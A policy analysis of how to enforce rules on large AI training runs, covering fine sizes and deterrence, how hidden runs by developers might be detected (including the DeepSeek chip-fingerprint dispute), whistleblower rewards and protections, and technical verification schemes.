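Daily fines could make notification rules much easier to enforce, but none of these fines would enforce the ban. Even New York's proposed rate for repeat violations comes to only $3.3 billion over three years, less than the $5 billion gain.

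Some bills set a minimum fine instead. S. 2938, a Senate bill (text on Congress.wiki), would fine developers at least $1 million a day for failing to give the government required information or for deploying a system without doing so. *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, in Biometric Update, argues that this would probably stop companies from treating fines as a cost of doing business. That is plausible for a reporting duty, but at the minimum rate the fine would take almost 14 years to reach $5 billion.

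Warner's separate Secure A.I. Development Act would require developers to register frontier models before putting them on the market. PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026) describes a fine of at least $100,000 for each day an unregistered model remains available, so a developer that never offered its model to anyone would apparently owe nothing.

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Companies that disobeyed could face civil or criminal penalties. A suspension could hurt a developer more than a fine, but the secretary would first have to learn of a hidden run.

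These federal bills are unlikely to pass. Mills reports that by 8 October the Senate had not scheduled a committee vote on Warner, Schatz and Kim's bill. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a separate measure in September, but Reuters's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that President Trump suggested he would not sign new rules for AI. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its current term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

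A federal law could weaken existing penalties. Reuters reports that the senators were considering a provision to stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks. Mills describes a House draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, that would override state laws on AI development for three years. If such a law replaced California's and New York's laws without creating its own reporting duty, developers would have less reason to disclose anything.

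### Should the fines be heavier?

The case for heavier fines is strongest where the law makes developers wait for permission. With a 10% chance of detection, the fine needed there is $2 billion, a tenth of the example developer's annual turnover, which is harsh but payable. Enforcing a ban would take a fine of $50 billion, which the developer couldn't pay because it is two and a half times its annual turnover.

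Companies object to the burden of these laws, although much of it comes from the checks that accompany a fine. *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, in the Washington Examiner, quotes Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology industry group, who warns that audits and data-sharing could put trade secrets and private records at risk. Raising the maximum fine does not itself require more audits or data-sharing, and a company that obeys the law would pay no fine unless the regulator made a mistake.

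Mistakes are a more serious concern, because under Article 101 the Commission can fine a provider for a negligent compute estimate as well as a dishonest one. If fines were much heavier, cautious developers would probably report runs that fall just below the threshold. This is a small burden if they only have to notify, but a large one if they then have to wait for a licence. Legislators could reserve the heaviest fines for deliberate concealment and protect reasonable errors, as California does for false statements. But authorities would then have to prove intent, which would make cases harder to win.

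Heavy fines could also drive developers out of a market. Suppose the developer with $20 billion in turnover earns $1 billion a year in profit from the EU, and the maximum fine rises to 30% of worldwide turnover, or $6 billion. If the developer were honest but had a 1% chance each year of wrongly receiving that fine, its expected annual loss would be $60 million, far too little to make leaving worthwhile. It would leave only if the chance exceeded about 17%. If it earned only $50 million a year in the EU, it would leave even at 1%. Once it stopped offering its models there, it would probably no longer have to notify the Commission, which would then know less about its training runs.

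## How likely is a hidden run to be discovered later?

A company that hides a training run has to keep it secret for years, and the resulting model may provide evidence of the run. If the company releases the model, outsiders can test how well it performs. If the company also publishes the parameters, they can look for traces of how it trained the model. Employees may also report a hidden run, but without such reports, investigators depend on what the company releases, buys and builds.

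### Estimating compute from performance

Equations called scaling laws describe how a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts unfamiliar text, falls as training compute increases. Loss in turn helps predict scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability. Erben and colleagues, in their study for the Joint Research Centre, suggest that a regulator could work backwards, testing a released model and inferring from its scores how much compute its pre-training took. This requires no confidential information, and regulators could use it for spot checks on models that supposedly fall well below the threshold. However, they claim only that the method could work "in theory".

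When a regulator uses a scaling law to estimate compute from a model's loss, small errors in the loss become large errors in the compute. In a simple version of the law, loss is proportional to compute^−b. An influential 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues found that b was about 0.05 for language models. At that value, doubling the compute reduces the loss by only 3.4%, because 2^−0.05 ≈ 0.966. A regulator whose estimate of the loss is 3.4% too low will therefore estimate the compute at twice the true figure. If the loss estimate is 11% too low, the compute estimate will be ten times the true figure.

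Better algorithms add to the error by making scaling laws out of date. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing advanced AI models, says algorithms have improved about as quickly as training compute, which has grown more than fourfold a year. At that rate, a regulator whose scaling law is a year out of date could mistake an honest developer's run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP for one of 1.2 × 10^25, which is above the EU threshold. A dishonest developer could also claim that its model performs well because of better algorithms.

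Distillation, or training one model with the help of a stronger one, makes the estimate even harder because the new model's abilities depend partly on the compute used for the stronger model. A company could secretly train a large model, use it to train a small one, and release only the small one with an accurate declaration. Unusually good scores might then be a sign of a hidden larger model, but the company could also have distilled a competitor's model.

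Heavy post-training, meaning further training after the main run, can raise scores in mathematics or programming well above what a pre-training scaling law would predict. Models can also score higher by using more computing power while answering, which is not training compute. Erben and colleagues say that such techniques have weakened the link between pre-training compute and capability. A regulator could still use performance to decide which developers to question, but a score alone would rarely prove that a run had crossed a threshold.

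### The dispute over DeepSeek's chips

The best-known dispute between outsiders and a company over its account of its training involves the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The dispute is about American export controls, which restrict the chips Chinese companies can buy, rather than a duty to declare training runs. But it shows how much outsiders can learn about a run without access to the developer's data centres.

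DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that training its V3 model took 2.788 million chip-hours on a cluster of 2,048 H800s, at a rental cost of about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. Nvidia designed the H800, a restricted version of the H100, to comply with the export rules of the time. In 2025 DeepSeek reported that turning V3 into its reasoning model R1 cost another $294,000, using 512 H800s.

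DeepSeek's figures for V3 are consistent with one another. The company said the model used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Multiplying these two numbers together and then by six gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU threshold. The declared chips could perform that much computation at about a third of their usual peak speed, which is a plausible rate. But a developer can invent figures that agree, and Erben and colleagues concede that comparing a developer's own numbers would not expose fraudulent reporting.

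The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H800 and H100, and had spent about $1.6 billion on servers. This is consistent with the $5.6 million, because buying all of a company's hardware costs far more than renting part of it for two months. In June 2025, a US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had large numbers of H100s, which the export rules barred from China. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s.

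A senior US official later alleged, in February 2026, that DeepSeek had trained its newest model on Blackwell chips, according to The Straits Times' *China’s DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*. Blackwell is the generation of chips after Hopper, and the United States also bars it from China. The official believed that the chips were in Inner Mongolia, but would not say how the government knew. DeepSeek did not respond to requests for comment. China's foreign ministry said it was not aware of the circumstances, according to The Telegraph India's *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*.

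Technical evidence followed in November 2026 from Unemployment Labs, a research group led by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI. The group studied models whose developers had published the parameters. Before training, a program fills a model with a sequence of random-looking numbers determined by a starting value called a seed. The chip divides this work among its processor cores, so the same sequence ends up in different positions on chips with different numbers of cores. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* lists 132 cores for Hopper chips and 148 or 152 for Blackwell.

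Training changes most of a model's initial values, but some stay the same, such as those representing words that never appeared in the training data. The researchers searched for the seed and chip type that would reproduce these unchanged values. *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026) reports that a Blackwell chip exactly reproduced 445 of the 469 rows examined from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, while an H100 reproduced none. For V3, an H100 reproduced all 57,344 unchanged values and a Blackwell chip did not.

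The result for V3 fits DeepSeek's declaration but does not rule out that the company used H100s, because the H800 and H100 leave the same fingerprint, according to Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise*. The same article says the method gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, which is good evidence that it can tell chip generations apart. But Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* (2026) reports that no outside group had yet fully repeated the tests on physical chips.

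Even if the finding is correct, it does not prove that DeepSeek broke the law. The researchers said their evidence doesn't establish where the chips were or how DeepSeek got access to them (quoted in The Vanguard, *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips*, 2026). A developer could also set a model's starting weights on one kind of chip and train it on another. Some Chinese firms use data centres in countries such as Malaysia, where Nvidia is allowed to sell Blackwell chips (Mahadik, *How Nvidia’s export-banned Blackwell chips are showing up in Chinese AI models*, 2026). US officials also worried that a gap in the rules may have let Chinese companies acquire the chips through overseas subsidiaries (Stanciuc, *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells*, 2026).

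It is unclear whether the US government has penalised DeepSeek, and coverage of the November study mentions no penalty. Outsiders have shown, subject to replication, which generation of chips produced the starting numbers of DeepSeek's models, but they have not proved how many chips the company used or whether it obtained any of them illegally.

The case is still a warning to developers who plan to hide a run. In February, the US official expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs that it had used American chips. If the November finding is right, the company missed one. DeepSeek cannot recall parameters that people have already downloaded, so a technique invented years later could expose an old run. But a developer that knows about this fingerprint can overwrite the surviving numbers before publication, or avoid the risk by never publishing its parameters. The fingerprint also doesn't measure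 compute. The researchers estimated how many chips the models needed, but The Vanguard reports that they were not confident in the figures.

### How much corporate fraud comes to light?

Nobody knows what share of hidden training runs is ever discovered, because nobody knows how many there are. Researchers have the same difficulty with corporate fraud. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen to estimate how much fraud in large American companies normally goes unnoticed.

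Andersen audited Enron, an energy company whose accounting scandal broke in late 2001. About a fifth of large listed companies were Andersen clients at the time, and all of them had to find new auditors while journalists and investors searched their accounts for similar fraud. Dyck and colleagues looked only at frauds that had begun before this scrutiny, so the companies could not have anticipated it and changed their behaviour.

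Their estimate depends on two assumptions. One is that fraud had been equally common among Andersen's clients and other companies, which is plausible because Andersen's clients scored no worse on eight measures of actual or likely misconduct. The other is that the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud among the former clients. The share of companies with a revealed fraud is the share committing fraud multiplied by the chance of exposure. With equal fraud rates, and certain exposure for Andersen's former clients, the chance for other companies is

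share of other companies with a revealed fraud ÷ share of former Andersen clients with a revealed fraud

Dyck says in the University of Toronto's *Two out of three corporate frauds go undetected, research finds* that former Andersen clients had three times as much detected fraud as other companies. The study's best estimate is therefore that 33% of corporate frauds come to light in normal times (95% confidence interval: 24% to 45%). Estimates for different kinds of misconduct range from 29% to 52%.

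The 33% is an upper bound on the normal rate of exposure, since the extra scrutiny probably missed some frauds. If it exposed only 80% of frauds, the normal rate would be about 26%. The study also counts alleged frauds that companies settled out of court, so exposure did not require proof of intent. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) found that employees were among the main detectors of fraud, so the rate would presumably be lower without informants.

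A hidden run may be easier to find than accounting fraud because it needs thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, whereas an accountant can falsify a figure alone. But other differences could make it harder to find. Fraud costs investors money, and American lawyers look for false statements whenever a large company's share price drops sharply, whereas a hidden run may have no obvious victim to sue. Listed companies must also publish audited accounts every year, while no equivalent audit covers what an AI developer's chips have computed. And a company with false accounts often has to keep falsifying them, but a training run ends after a few months.

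### Models used only inside the company

*Certified Safe* is more optimistic about finding large runs. It calls training at this scale without detection "quite difficult", because few data centres can handle such runs and the cost is enormous. Regulators could also audit large data centres and require cloud companies to verify their customers' identities. The proposal therefore classes secret training as a "shallow" problem, one that regulators can readily solve.

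This confidence rested partly on the cluster reports that Executive Order 14110 required before its revocation. Cost is also a weaker obstacle at lower thresholds. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that a run of 10^25 FLOP costs roughly $7 million. A developer with billions in sales could easily hide that amount in its research budget and hide the run among legitimate work on a large cluster. The argument is stronger for runs that would occupy most of a very large cluster.

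*Certified Safe* is less confident about detecting models that a company secretly uses only for its own work, and it classes such use as a "deep" problem. It argues that the company must first train the model, and that regulators could detect the training. If they miss it, they have little other evidence. Outsiders can't test the model or examine its parameters. They might notice that the company's researchers have become unusually productive or that its products have improved, but better staff or better algorithms could explain either. This gap is serious because a company may gain a great deal from using a powerful model in its own research.

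### Delay and lost records

Even when investigators find a hidden run, they may be too late to punish anyone. US federal law generally gives the government five years to sue for a civil penalty. In *Gabelli v. SEC* (2013), the Supreme Court ruled that this period starts when a fraud occurs, not when the government discovers it. Legislators could set a longer period for AI developers, start it at discovery, or treat each day a run goes unreported as a new violation.

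Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that investigators discover and prove a hidden run. Within five years, the chance of detection is

1 − 0.95^5 ≈ 23%

Many of these discoveries would come late. If the developer discounts future fines at 20% a year, as in the earlier examples, the threat of these fines deters it only as much as a 14% chance of an immediate fine would.

The yearly chance of discovery is also likely to fall as evidence disappears. The best evidence of a run is the developer's own job logs, internal messages and saved copies of the unfinished model, all of which it can delete. Electricity bills, chip purchases and cloud invoices are harder to erase because other companies have copies. But they show only that chips were running, which the developer could explain as ordinary service to customers.

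If the chance of detection is 10% in the first year and halves each year, the cumulative chance over five years is 18%. Abolishing the time limit on prosecution would raise it only to 19%. Legislators would therefore gain more by requiring developers to preserve their logs, and punishing deletion, than by giving prosecutors more time. The AI Act already requires a foreign developer's EU representative to keep a model's technical documentation for ten years after the model reaches the market. That documentation could help prove that a developer understated a declared run, but not that it trained a model it never put on the market.

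### A rough estimate

There is no reliable figure for the chance of detection, but the evidence supports rough judgements. The table divides detection into suspicion, evidence and proof. Its inputs are guesses, and they assume that a company hides the run among other work on a large cluster, with no informant and no special technical checks.

| Stage | Released model | Model used only inside the company |
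|---|---|---|
| An outsider suspects a hidden run | 30–60% | 5–20% |
| Investigators then obtain evidence | 30–60% | 30–60% |
| The evidence proves a violation in time | 50–70% | 50–70% |
| Chance of detection | 5–25% | 1–8% |

The upper figure for a released model is below the 33% for corporate fraud because the fraud estimate is an upper bound, includes cases that employees exposed, and doesn't require proof in court. The range for an internal model is lower mainly because outsiders have little reason to suspect it.

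At these rates, the EU's maximum fine of $600 million would deter the developer in the previous section's example from evading a notification duty if it planned to release the model. If it planned to use the model only internally, and the duty applied, the chance of detection could fall below the break-even point of 3%, so the fine might not deter it. Evading a licensing rule would gain the developer $200 million, so deterring that would require a fine of $800 million to $4 billion for a released model and $2.5 billion to $20 billion for an internal one.

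## Can whistleblowers be relied on to expose hidden runs?

The estimates above assume that nobody inside the company talks. An informant can tell investigators that a hidden run took place, when it happened, which cluster to examine and who decided to hide it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, pays informants for this kind of help. Its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) describes one informant who explained complicated transactions, identified witnesses and documents, and helped staff prepare subpoenas.

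### How many people know

Researchers, cluster engineers, the managers who allocate chips and the finance staff who pay for them may all know about a large training run, but fewer of them will know that it is illegal. An engineer may have worked on the run without knowing whether the company declared it, and a company lawyer may know that it was not declared but not how much compute it used. Even a partial account could give a regulator grounds to demand the logs.

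If n people know enough to report a run, and each has an independent probability q of doing so, the chance that at least one of them reports it is

1 − (1 − q)^n

Suppose q is 1%. The chance of a report is then 39% with 50 potential informants and 10% with ten. If an informant's help lets investigators obtain evidence in 60–80% of cases and prove a violation in 50–70% of those, the chance of detection through informants is 12–22% with 50 people and 3–5% with ten. These inputs are guesses, and assuming that informants act independently probably overstates the chance of a report, because colleagues who trust the same managers may all stay silent.

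For a model used only inside the company, the previous section's estimate of the chance of detection without informants was 1–8%. A chance of 12–22% would be enough for the EU's maximum fine to deter the developer with $20 billion in turnover from evading a notification duty, where the break-even chance is 3%, but not a licensing rule, where it is 33%.

### Why people report, and what it costs them

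In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) examined whistleblowers in 15 industries between 1978 and 2020. They drew a random sample from two public lists of notable cases and reconstructed each person's motives from interviews and news reports. They give ranges where information was missing.

At least 87% of the whistleblowers appeared to have moral motives, and at least a third also held a grudge. Money was a motive in 27% of cases, but this includes rewards that people expected from their own employers. Only 17% hoped for money from outside their employer, and only four of the 30 used a legal process that could have paid them. The sample is therefore weak evidence of how many more people would report if large rewards were widely available.

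Employers retaliated against 57–67% of the whistleblowers, and reporting harmed the careers of 43–57%. At least 13% received death threats. Many also doubted that anyone would act on their reports.

In the 19 cases where the wrongdoing was continuous and had a known end, it lasted a median of three years. A report that took three years would come too late to stop a training run, though it could still lead to a fine. Informants did not always cause the delay. At least two-thirds first reported the problem within a year of discovering it, but half of those first reports went to someone inside the organisation, which is little use if managers ordered the concealment.

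The study's main weakness is that it includes only people who reported successfully, and mostly famous ones. It shows that most of these whistleblowers had moral motives, but it doesn't show that most people with moral objections speak up. Beri and Baker acknowledge this problem and tried to reduce it by also looking at colleagues who stayed silent. They note that a separate study of pharmaceutical whistleblowers also found integrity, justice and altruism to be the main motives. But neither study gives the probability that an employee who knows about a hidden run will report it, which the formula above needs.

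Employees may also have weaker moral motives to report some violations than others. An employee who believes her company has secretly trained a dangerous model may risk her career to report it, but she is less likely to do so over a missed notification for a model she considers harmless.

### Do informants deter violations?

Studies of deterrence test whether companies behave better when informants are more likely to expose them. Berger and Lee (2022), in *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, examined the SEC's reward programme, which began in 2011. The programme covered all listed companies at almost the same time, which left no unaffected group for comparison. However, some states already rewarded people who exposed fraud against the state, which could include fraud at companies in which state pension funds held shares. Berger and Lee therefore compared companies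 that first faced paid informants in 2011 with companies that already faced them under state law.

The probability of fraud at the newly exposed companies fell by 12–22% relative to the others. According to Berger and Lee, the earlier state laws had reduced it by 11.5%, and by more where informants could earn more. The researchers measured fraud with a score that predicts accounting manipulation from a company's financial figures, so the results don't show how many proven frauds the programme prevented. If rewards had a similar effect on hidden training runs, about four out of five would still take place.

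Another American law, the False Claims Act, lets private individuals sue companies that overcharge the federal government and keep 15–30% of the money recovered. In *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?*, Leder-Luis (2023) studied four groups of these lawsuits involving Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older and disabled Americans. For each group, he compared spending on the disputed treatment with spending on other care that had followed a similar trend before the lawsuits. He estimated that cases with $1.9 billion in settlements saved Medicare $18.9 billion over five years by discouraging similar claims.

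Marginal Revolution's *Privatizing Law Enforcement* (2025) objects that Leder-Luis's method can match spending from different years, which gives the researcher one more choice that could affect the result, but accepts the conclusion because the estimated savings are so large. The uneven spread of those savings is a bigger concern. His presentation *Fighting Health Care Fraud* (2026) attributes $17.5 billion of them to one group of cases, in which hospitals manipulated extra payments for unusually expensive patients. The Botox cases produced no savings. The study also measures what happened after particular lawsuits, not what would happen if the law didn't exist.

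Lawsuits did much less against small companies. In *Ambulance Taxis*, Eliason, League and colleagues (2021) studied firms that charged Medicare for driving dialysis patients who didn't need an ambulance. The paper describes the civil suits against these firms as whistleblower lawsuits, and Leder-Luis, who worked on the study, says they had no effect. Criminal cases reduced payments by about 20%, and a rule requiring approval before payment reduced them by 68%. The authorities had prosecuted only about 100 of 3,000 firms, and many firms owned little more than an ambulance. A large AI developer is more like a hospital, which cannot easily close and reopen under another name. But a developer that hides a run in a subsidiary with few assets may be as hard to deter as the ambulance firms.

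Evidence from secret bank accounts suggests that a single leak can frighten people who were not named in it. In February 2008, the public learned that a former technician at LGT Bank in Liechtenstein had given customer records to tax authorities. In *The Deterrence Effect of Whistleblowing*, Johannesen and Stolper (2021) found that foreign deposits in tax havens fell by more than 10% that quarter compared with deposits in other banking centres.

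Johannesen and Stolper also tracked the shares of 46 Swiss banks that were later found to have helped customers evade tax. Over four days, these shares lost 2.2% relative to their normal performance, and the shares of banks that American prosecutors later investigated lost 6.1%. Shares of Swiss banks with no known link to tax evasion did not fall unusually. The falls in deposits and share prices don't directly measure tax evasion, because customers could have hidden their money elsewhere. However, the wider financial crisis is unlikely to explain the result, given the differences between banks.

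Twelve later leaks had much smaller effects. The researchers think bankers and customers learned from the first leak about a risk they had overlooked, and learned little new from the later ones. The first exposure of a hidden training run could likewise worry every developer with something to hide, but it would change their behaviour less if they already assume that employees may talk.

### Protection for people who report

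The EU's AI Office has an online reporting tool for people who work with providers of general-purpose models, including contractors. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains that they can submit a report anonymously, follow its progress and answer questions through a secure inbox. The inbox is useful because an investigator will often need to ask which cluster or team a report refers to.

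The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive prohibits employers from punishing people who report breaches of certain EU laws, and Article 87 of the AI Act extends it to breaches of the Act. An employer that dismisses someone who has reported a breach must prove that it had another reason. The directive also protects people who break a secrecy agreement if they reasonably believed that this was necessary to reveal the breach. But it may do little for an engineer who works in California and is dismissed there.

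California's SB 53 bars developers of frontier models from retaliating against employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. But these protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who maintains the cluster may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report suspected violations to the authorities.

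A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report security weaknesses, violations of federal AI law or a company's failure to deal with a specific danger. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 and tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). No federal law now requires developers to declare large runs, so an employee who reported a hidden run might have to show that it was dangerous, not just undeclared, to be protected.

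Secrecy agreements can discourage employees from reporting violations even where the law would protect them. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had told departing employees they could lose equity they had already earned unless they signed an agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI withdrew the terms after the report. Companies have legitimate secrets, so Baker and colleagues suggest agreeing in advance on what informants may disclose. Under their proposal, informants could describe the violation in general terms and share information that helps investigators, but could not transfer models, data or code.

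*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes offering employees in other countries guaranteed asylum and reporting channels that can withstand intense state surveillance. It estimates that the programme could be ready within a year.

### Small fines produce small rewards

None of these European or Californian protections gives informants a share of the fine. The SEC pays its informants 10–30% of the money it collects in cases with sanctions above $1 million. In the financial year that ended in September 2026, it awarded more than $158 million to 65 people, an average of about $2.4 million, according to Legal 500's *SEC Enforcement 2026 Year In Review* (2026). The annual total varies widely. Bracewell's *Fewer Cases, Sharper Focus* (2026) puts it at about $600 million in 2023 and $60 million in 2025.

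Beri and Baker recommend a similar percentage for AI, or a higher one if the fines are too small. The table shows what the SEC's percentages would yield under existing AI laws. The last column assumes a 25% chance that a report leads to the maximum fine and that the developer pays it.

| Maximum fine | Informant's share | Expected value before reporting |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation: $1 million | $100,000–$300,000 | $25,000–$75,000 |
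| SB 53, three years of omitted summaries: $12 million | $1.2–3.6 million | $300,000–$900,000 |
| EU, developer with $20 billion in turnover: $600 million | $60–180 million | $15–45 million |

Suppose a researcher earns $1 million a year in salary and equity, and reporting a hidden run would keep her out of the industry for three years. She would lose $3 million, which is 40 times the highest expected reward for a single violation of SB 53. For her expected reward to match that loss, the fine would have to be $40 million if she received 30% of it, or $120 million if she received 10%. Under the SEC's rules, a $1 million fine would earn her nothing, because sanctions must exceed $1 million.

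Some researchers have far more to lose. Beri and Baker cite a claim by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that Meta had offered several of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. An informant may also own shares in the company she reports. If she owns $10 million in shares and the scandal cuts their value by 5%, she loses $500,000, more than the largest possible reward from a $1 million fine.

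Low fines therefore weaken deterrence both by costing the developer little and by giving its employees little reason to report it. Where rewards are a share of the fine, doubling the fine could more than double the expected penalty, because the chance of detection might rise as well. But this works only if the developer can pay. The SEC describes an informant who greatly helped an investigation but received no payment because the agency had not collected any money when it decided on the award.

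### Rewards that don't depend on the fine

A government could instead pay a fixed sum from a public fund. The LGT technician sold his data to German intelligence for about €4.2 million, which was not a percentage of any fine. A fixed reward of $12 million, with a 25% chance of payment, would offset the researcher's expected loss of $3 million even under SB 53. A government could also promise to replace the earnings of informants whose reports prove correct.

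However, Beri and Baker warn that a reward larger than the fine would let an employer and an employee break the law together and share the profit. With a $12 million reward and a $1 million fine, they would gain $11 million. A large developer would be unlikely to risk its reputation for that, but a small company might. The government could refuse to pay anyone who took part in the violation, but many of the best witnesses to a hidden run will have worked on it. A better rule would exclude those who planned the concealment and reduce the payment to others who knowingly helped. The SEC reduced four awards in 2025 because the informants had participated in the misconduct or profited from it.

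Cash rewards are more awkward under a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which contains a draft treaty, warns that a state offering them may seem to be paying another state's citizens to defect.

Payment might also weaken people's moral motivation to report. Beri and Baker say the experimental evidence on this conflicts, but a review they cite found that rewards make people more likely to report overall. Most people in their sample acted at least partly on principle, so a reward may not have to cover everything an informant loses.

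### False reports

Large rewards can attract people who are mistaken or dishonest. The SEC received about 27,000 tips in 2025, and two people sent roughly 12,000 of them. *SEC, CFTC Whistleblower Awards Rebound From 2025 Lows* (Jarvis, 2026) reports that lawyers who represent whistleblowers now say AI is causing a surge in tips.

Beri and Baker reply that false tips weaken compliance only if they lead to penalties. The regulator can avoid wrongful penalties by investigating tips carefully, but this takes staff. Critics of the SEC's programme say even its 30–50 employees are too few to sift the tips, and the AI Office also has few people to spare.

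The False Claims Act also discourages weak cases by making whistleblowers hire their own lawyers and bring the lawsuit themselves. This would suit an employee with documents better than one with only a well-founded suspicion. If the informant names a cluster and a date, a report of a hidden run may still be easier to check than many other tips, because investigators can compare the claim with the cluster's logs and electricity use.

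### When fewer people need to know

If a company divides a project among separate teams, few employees may have a clear view of the whole run. Baker and colleagues suggest giving employees stronger moral, social or financial reasons to report, but doubt that these would overcome a determined effort to divide the work and cultivate loyalty.

AI systems could further reduce the number of human witnesses by doing more of a training run's programming and monitoring. If the number of people who know enough to report falls from 50 to five, the chance of a report in the earlier example falls from 39% to 5%. To restore it to 39%, each of the five would have to be almost ten times as likely to speak up. Some human witnesses would probably remain, since people still buy chips, build data centres and approve budgets, but they may not know what the chips are computing.

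Regulators could question employees instead of waiting for them to come forward. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes interviewing AI developers' staff in neutral places, with guarantees of their safety, and describes this as feasible within a year. Employees who are interviewed don't have to decide whether to start an investigation, and they aren't singled out if inspectors routinely interview many people. Interviews would still expose a hidden run only if inspectors chose people who knew about it and were willing to tell the truth.

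The same paper suggests that states could agree to train AI models not to help anyone violate a treaty, and check this by repeating parts of the training. This could make it harder to replace reluctant employees with AI. But inspectors could check only the models they knew about, and a developer might use an undeclared one.

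## What can technical checks prove, and what do they leave open?

Informants can expose a hidden run only if someone who knows about it decides to talk. Technical checks rely instead on records and measurements, such as a cluster's job-scheduling logs, public registers of training runs, or comparisons between the chips a developer bought and the chips it declared. How much these checks can prove depends on whether the developer understated a run's compute, split the run into parts, disguised it as other work on a declared cluster, or used an undeclared cluster.

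### Checks that need no new hardware

Understated compute is the easiest violation to investigate, because the regulator knows which run to examine. Besides comparing the estimates based on hardware and on parameters, the regulator could make a third from the electricity the run consumed, as Erben and colleagues suggest. The AI Act requires developers to document a model's known or estimated energy consumption, and the Commission can ask for these records, but they too come from the developer. Electricity use is also a better guide to how many chips ran, and for how long, than to how efficiently they worked, so it might not show whether utilisation was 30% or 40%. That difference decided whether the run in the first section's example crossed the EU threshold.

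Cloud companies' records are more independent. These companies already measure how customers use their chips for billing and maintenance, and tens of thousands of chips working together for weeks over a fast network are a strong sign of a large training run. The records can also be used to calculate a run's maximum size. For example, 500 H100s rented for 90 days can perform at most 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP in the usual number format, even at peak speed, so those chips alone could not have carried out a run above the EU threshold.

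That calculation covers only one supplier. A regulator would have to know which accounts belong to the same developer, and add up what they rented, to rule out a run split between several cloud companies. Erben and colleagues describe identity checks like those banks use against money laundering, in which cloud companies would record who owns a large customer and why it needs the chips. Executive Order 14110 included a basic version of these checks for foreign customers of American cloud companies.

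The regulator has to trust the cloud company, which is harder if that company also owns the developer. Most of the data already exist, so the main obstacle is legal, because a European regulator has limited power over data centres abroad. Erben and colleagues therefore consider a voluntary scheme, in which developers ask their cloud companies to confirm their figures. This could help an honest developer defend a declared run, but a developer hiding a run would not request its records.

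A map of large clusters would help regulators decide where to look. They could compile one from public statements (Meta, for example, announced it was acquiring 350,000 H100s), compulsory reports and chip sellers' records of large sales. If a company bought many more chips than it declared, it could have an undeclared cluster. Erben and colleagues would use satellite images and other surveillance only as a last resort, against high-risk companies suspected of persistent fraud.

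A map shows who could have carried out a large training run, but not what their chips computed. A developer that owns its cluster has no outside supplier whose records inspectors could check against its account. To find a disguised run there, inspectors need evidence from the chips themselves.

### Recording what the chips computed

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, which takes its title from a language model, proposes a scheme with three parts:

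1. At random moments, software built into each AI chip copies the section of a model's parameters that the chip holds in memory. The developer stores the copy, and the chip stores its hash, a short digital fingerprint that in practice matches only that copy.
2. The developer keeps a record of each training run, including its data, its settings and intermediate versions of the model. If an inspector finds a fingerprint, the developer must show which run produced it. Secure computers that both sides trust then repeat short stretches of that run to test the record.
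3. Governments maintain a directory of AI chips and their owners, starting at the factories. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories in the world could make sufficiently advanced chips.

Inspectors would pick chips at random from the directory and either visit the data centre or ask the developer to send the chips to a neutral site. They would confirm each serial number, read the fingerprints and check for tampering. A single chip could expose a hidden run that used thousands of chips, because the record behind its fingerprint shows the run's size. That record would also show whether the developer had understated the compute.

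Inspectors would have to trust the chipmaker, whose software creates the fingerprints, and the governments that maintain the directory. They would also need a reliable way to tell a true training record from an invented one. Shavit leaves this problem open because existing methods rely on rules of thumb. He expects inspectors to gain some advantage by keeping their tests secret, since a developer would have to submit its record without knowing the tests.

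Some chips would remain outside the scheme. By 2023, companies had already bought hundreds of thousands of chips without the necessary security features. Shavit would also exempt some AI chips used for other work, such as climate modelling, until inspectors can reliably tell that work from training. He acknowledges that the guarantee would then cover only the chips that developers let inspectors monitor. Erben and colleagues say that the technology for such a scheme is not available yet and that using it comprehensively would take a concerted global effort.

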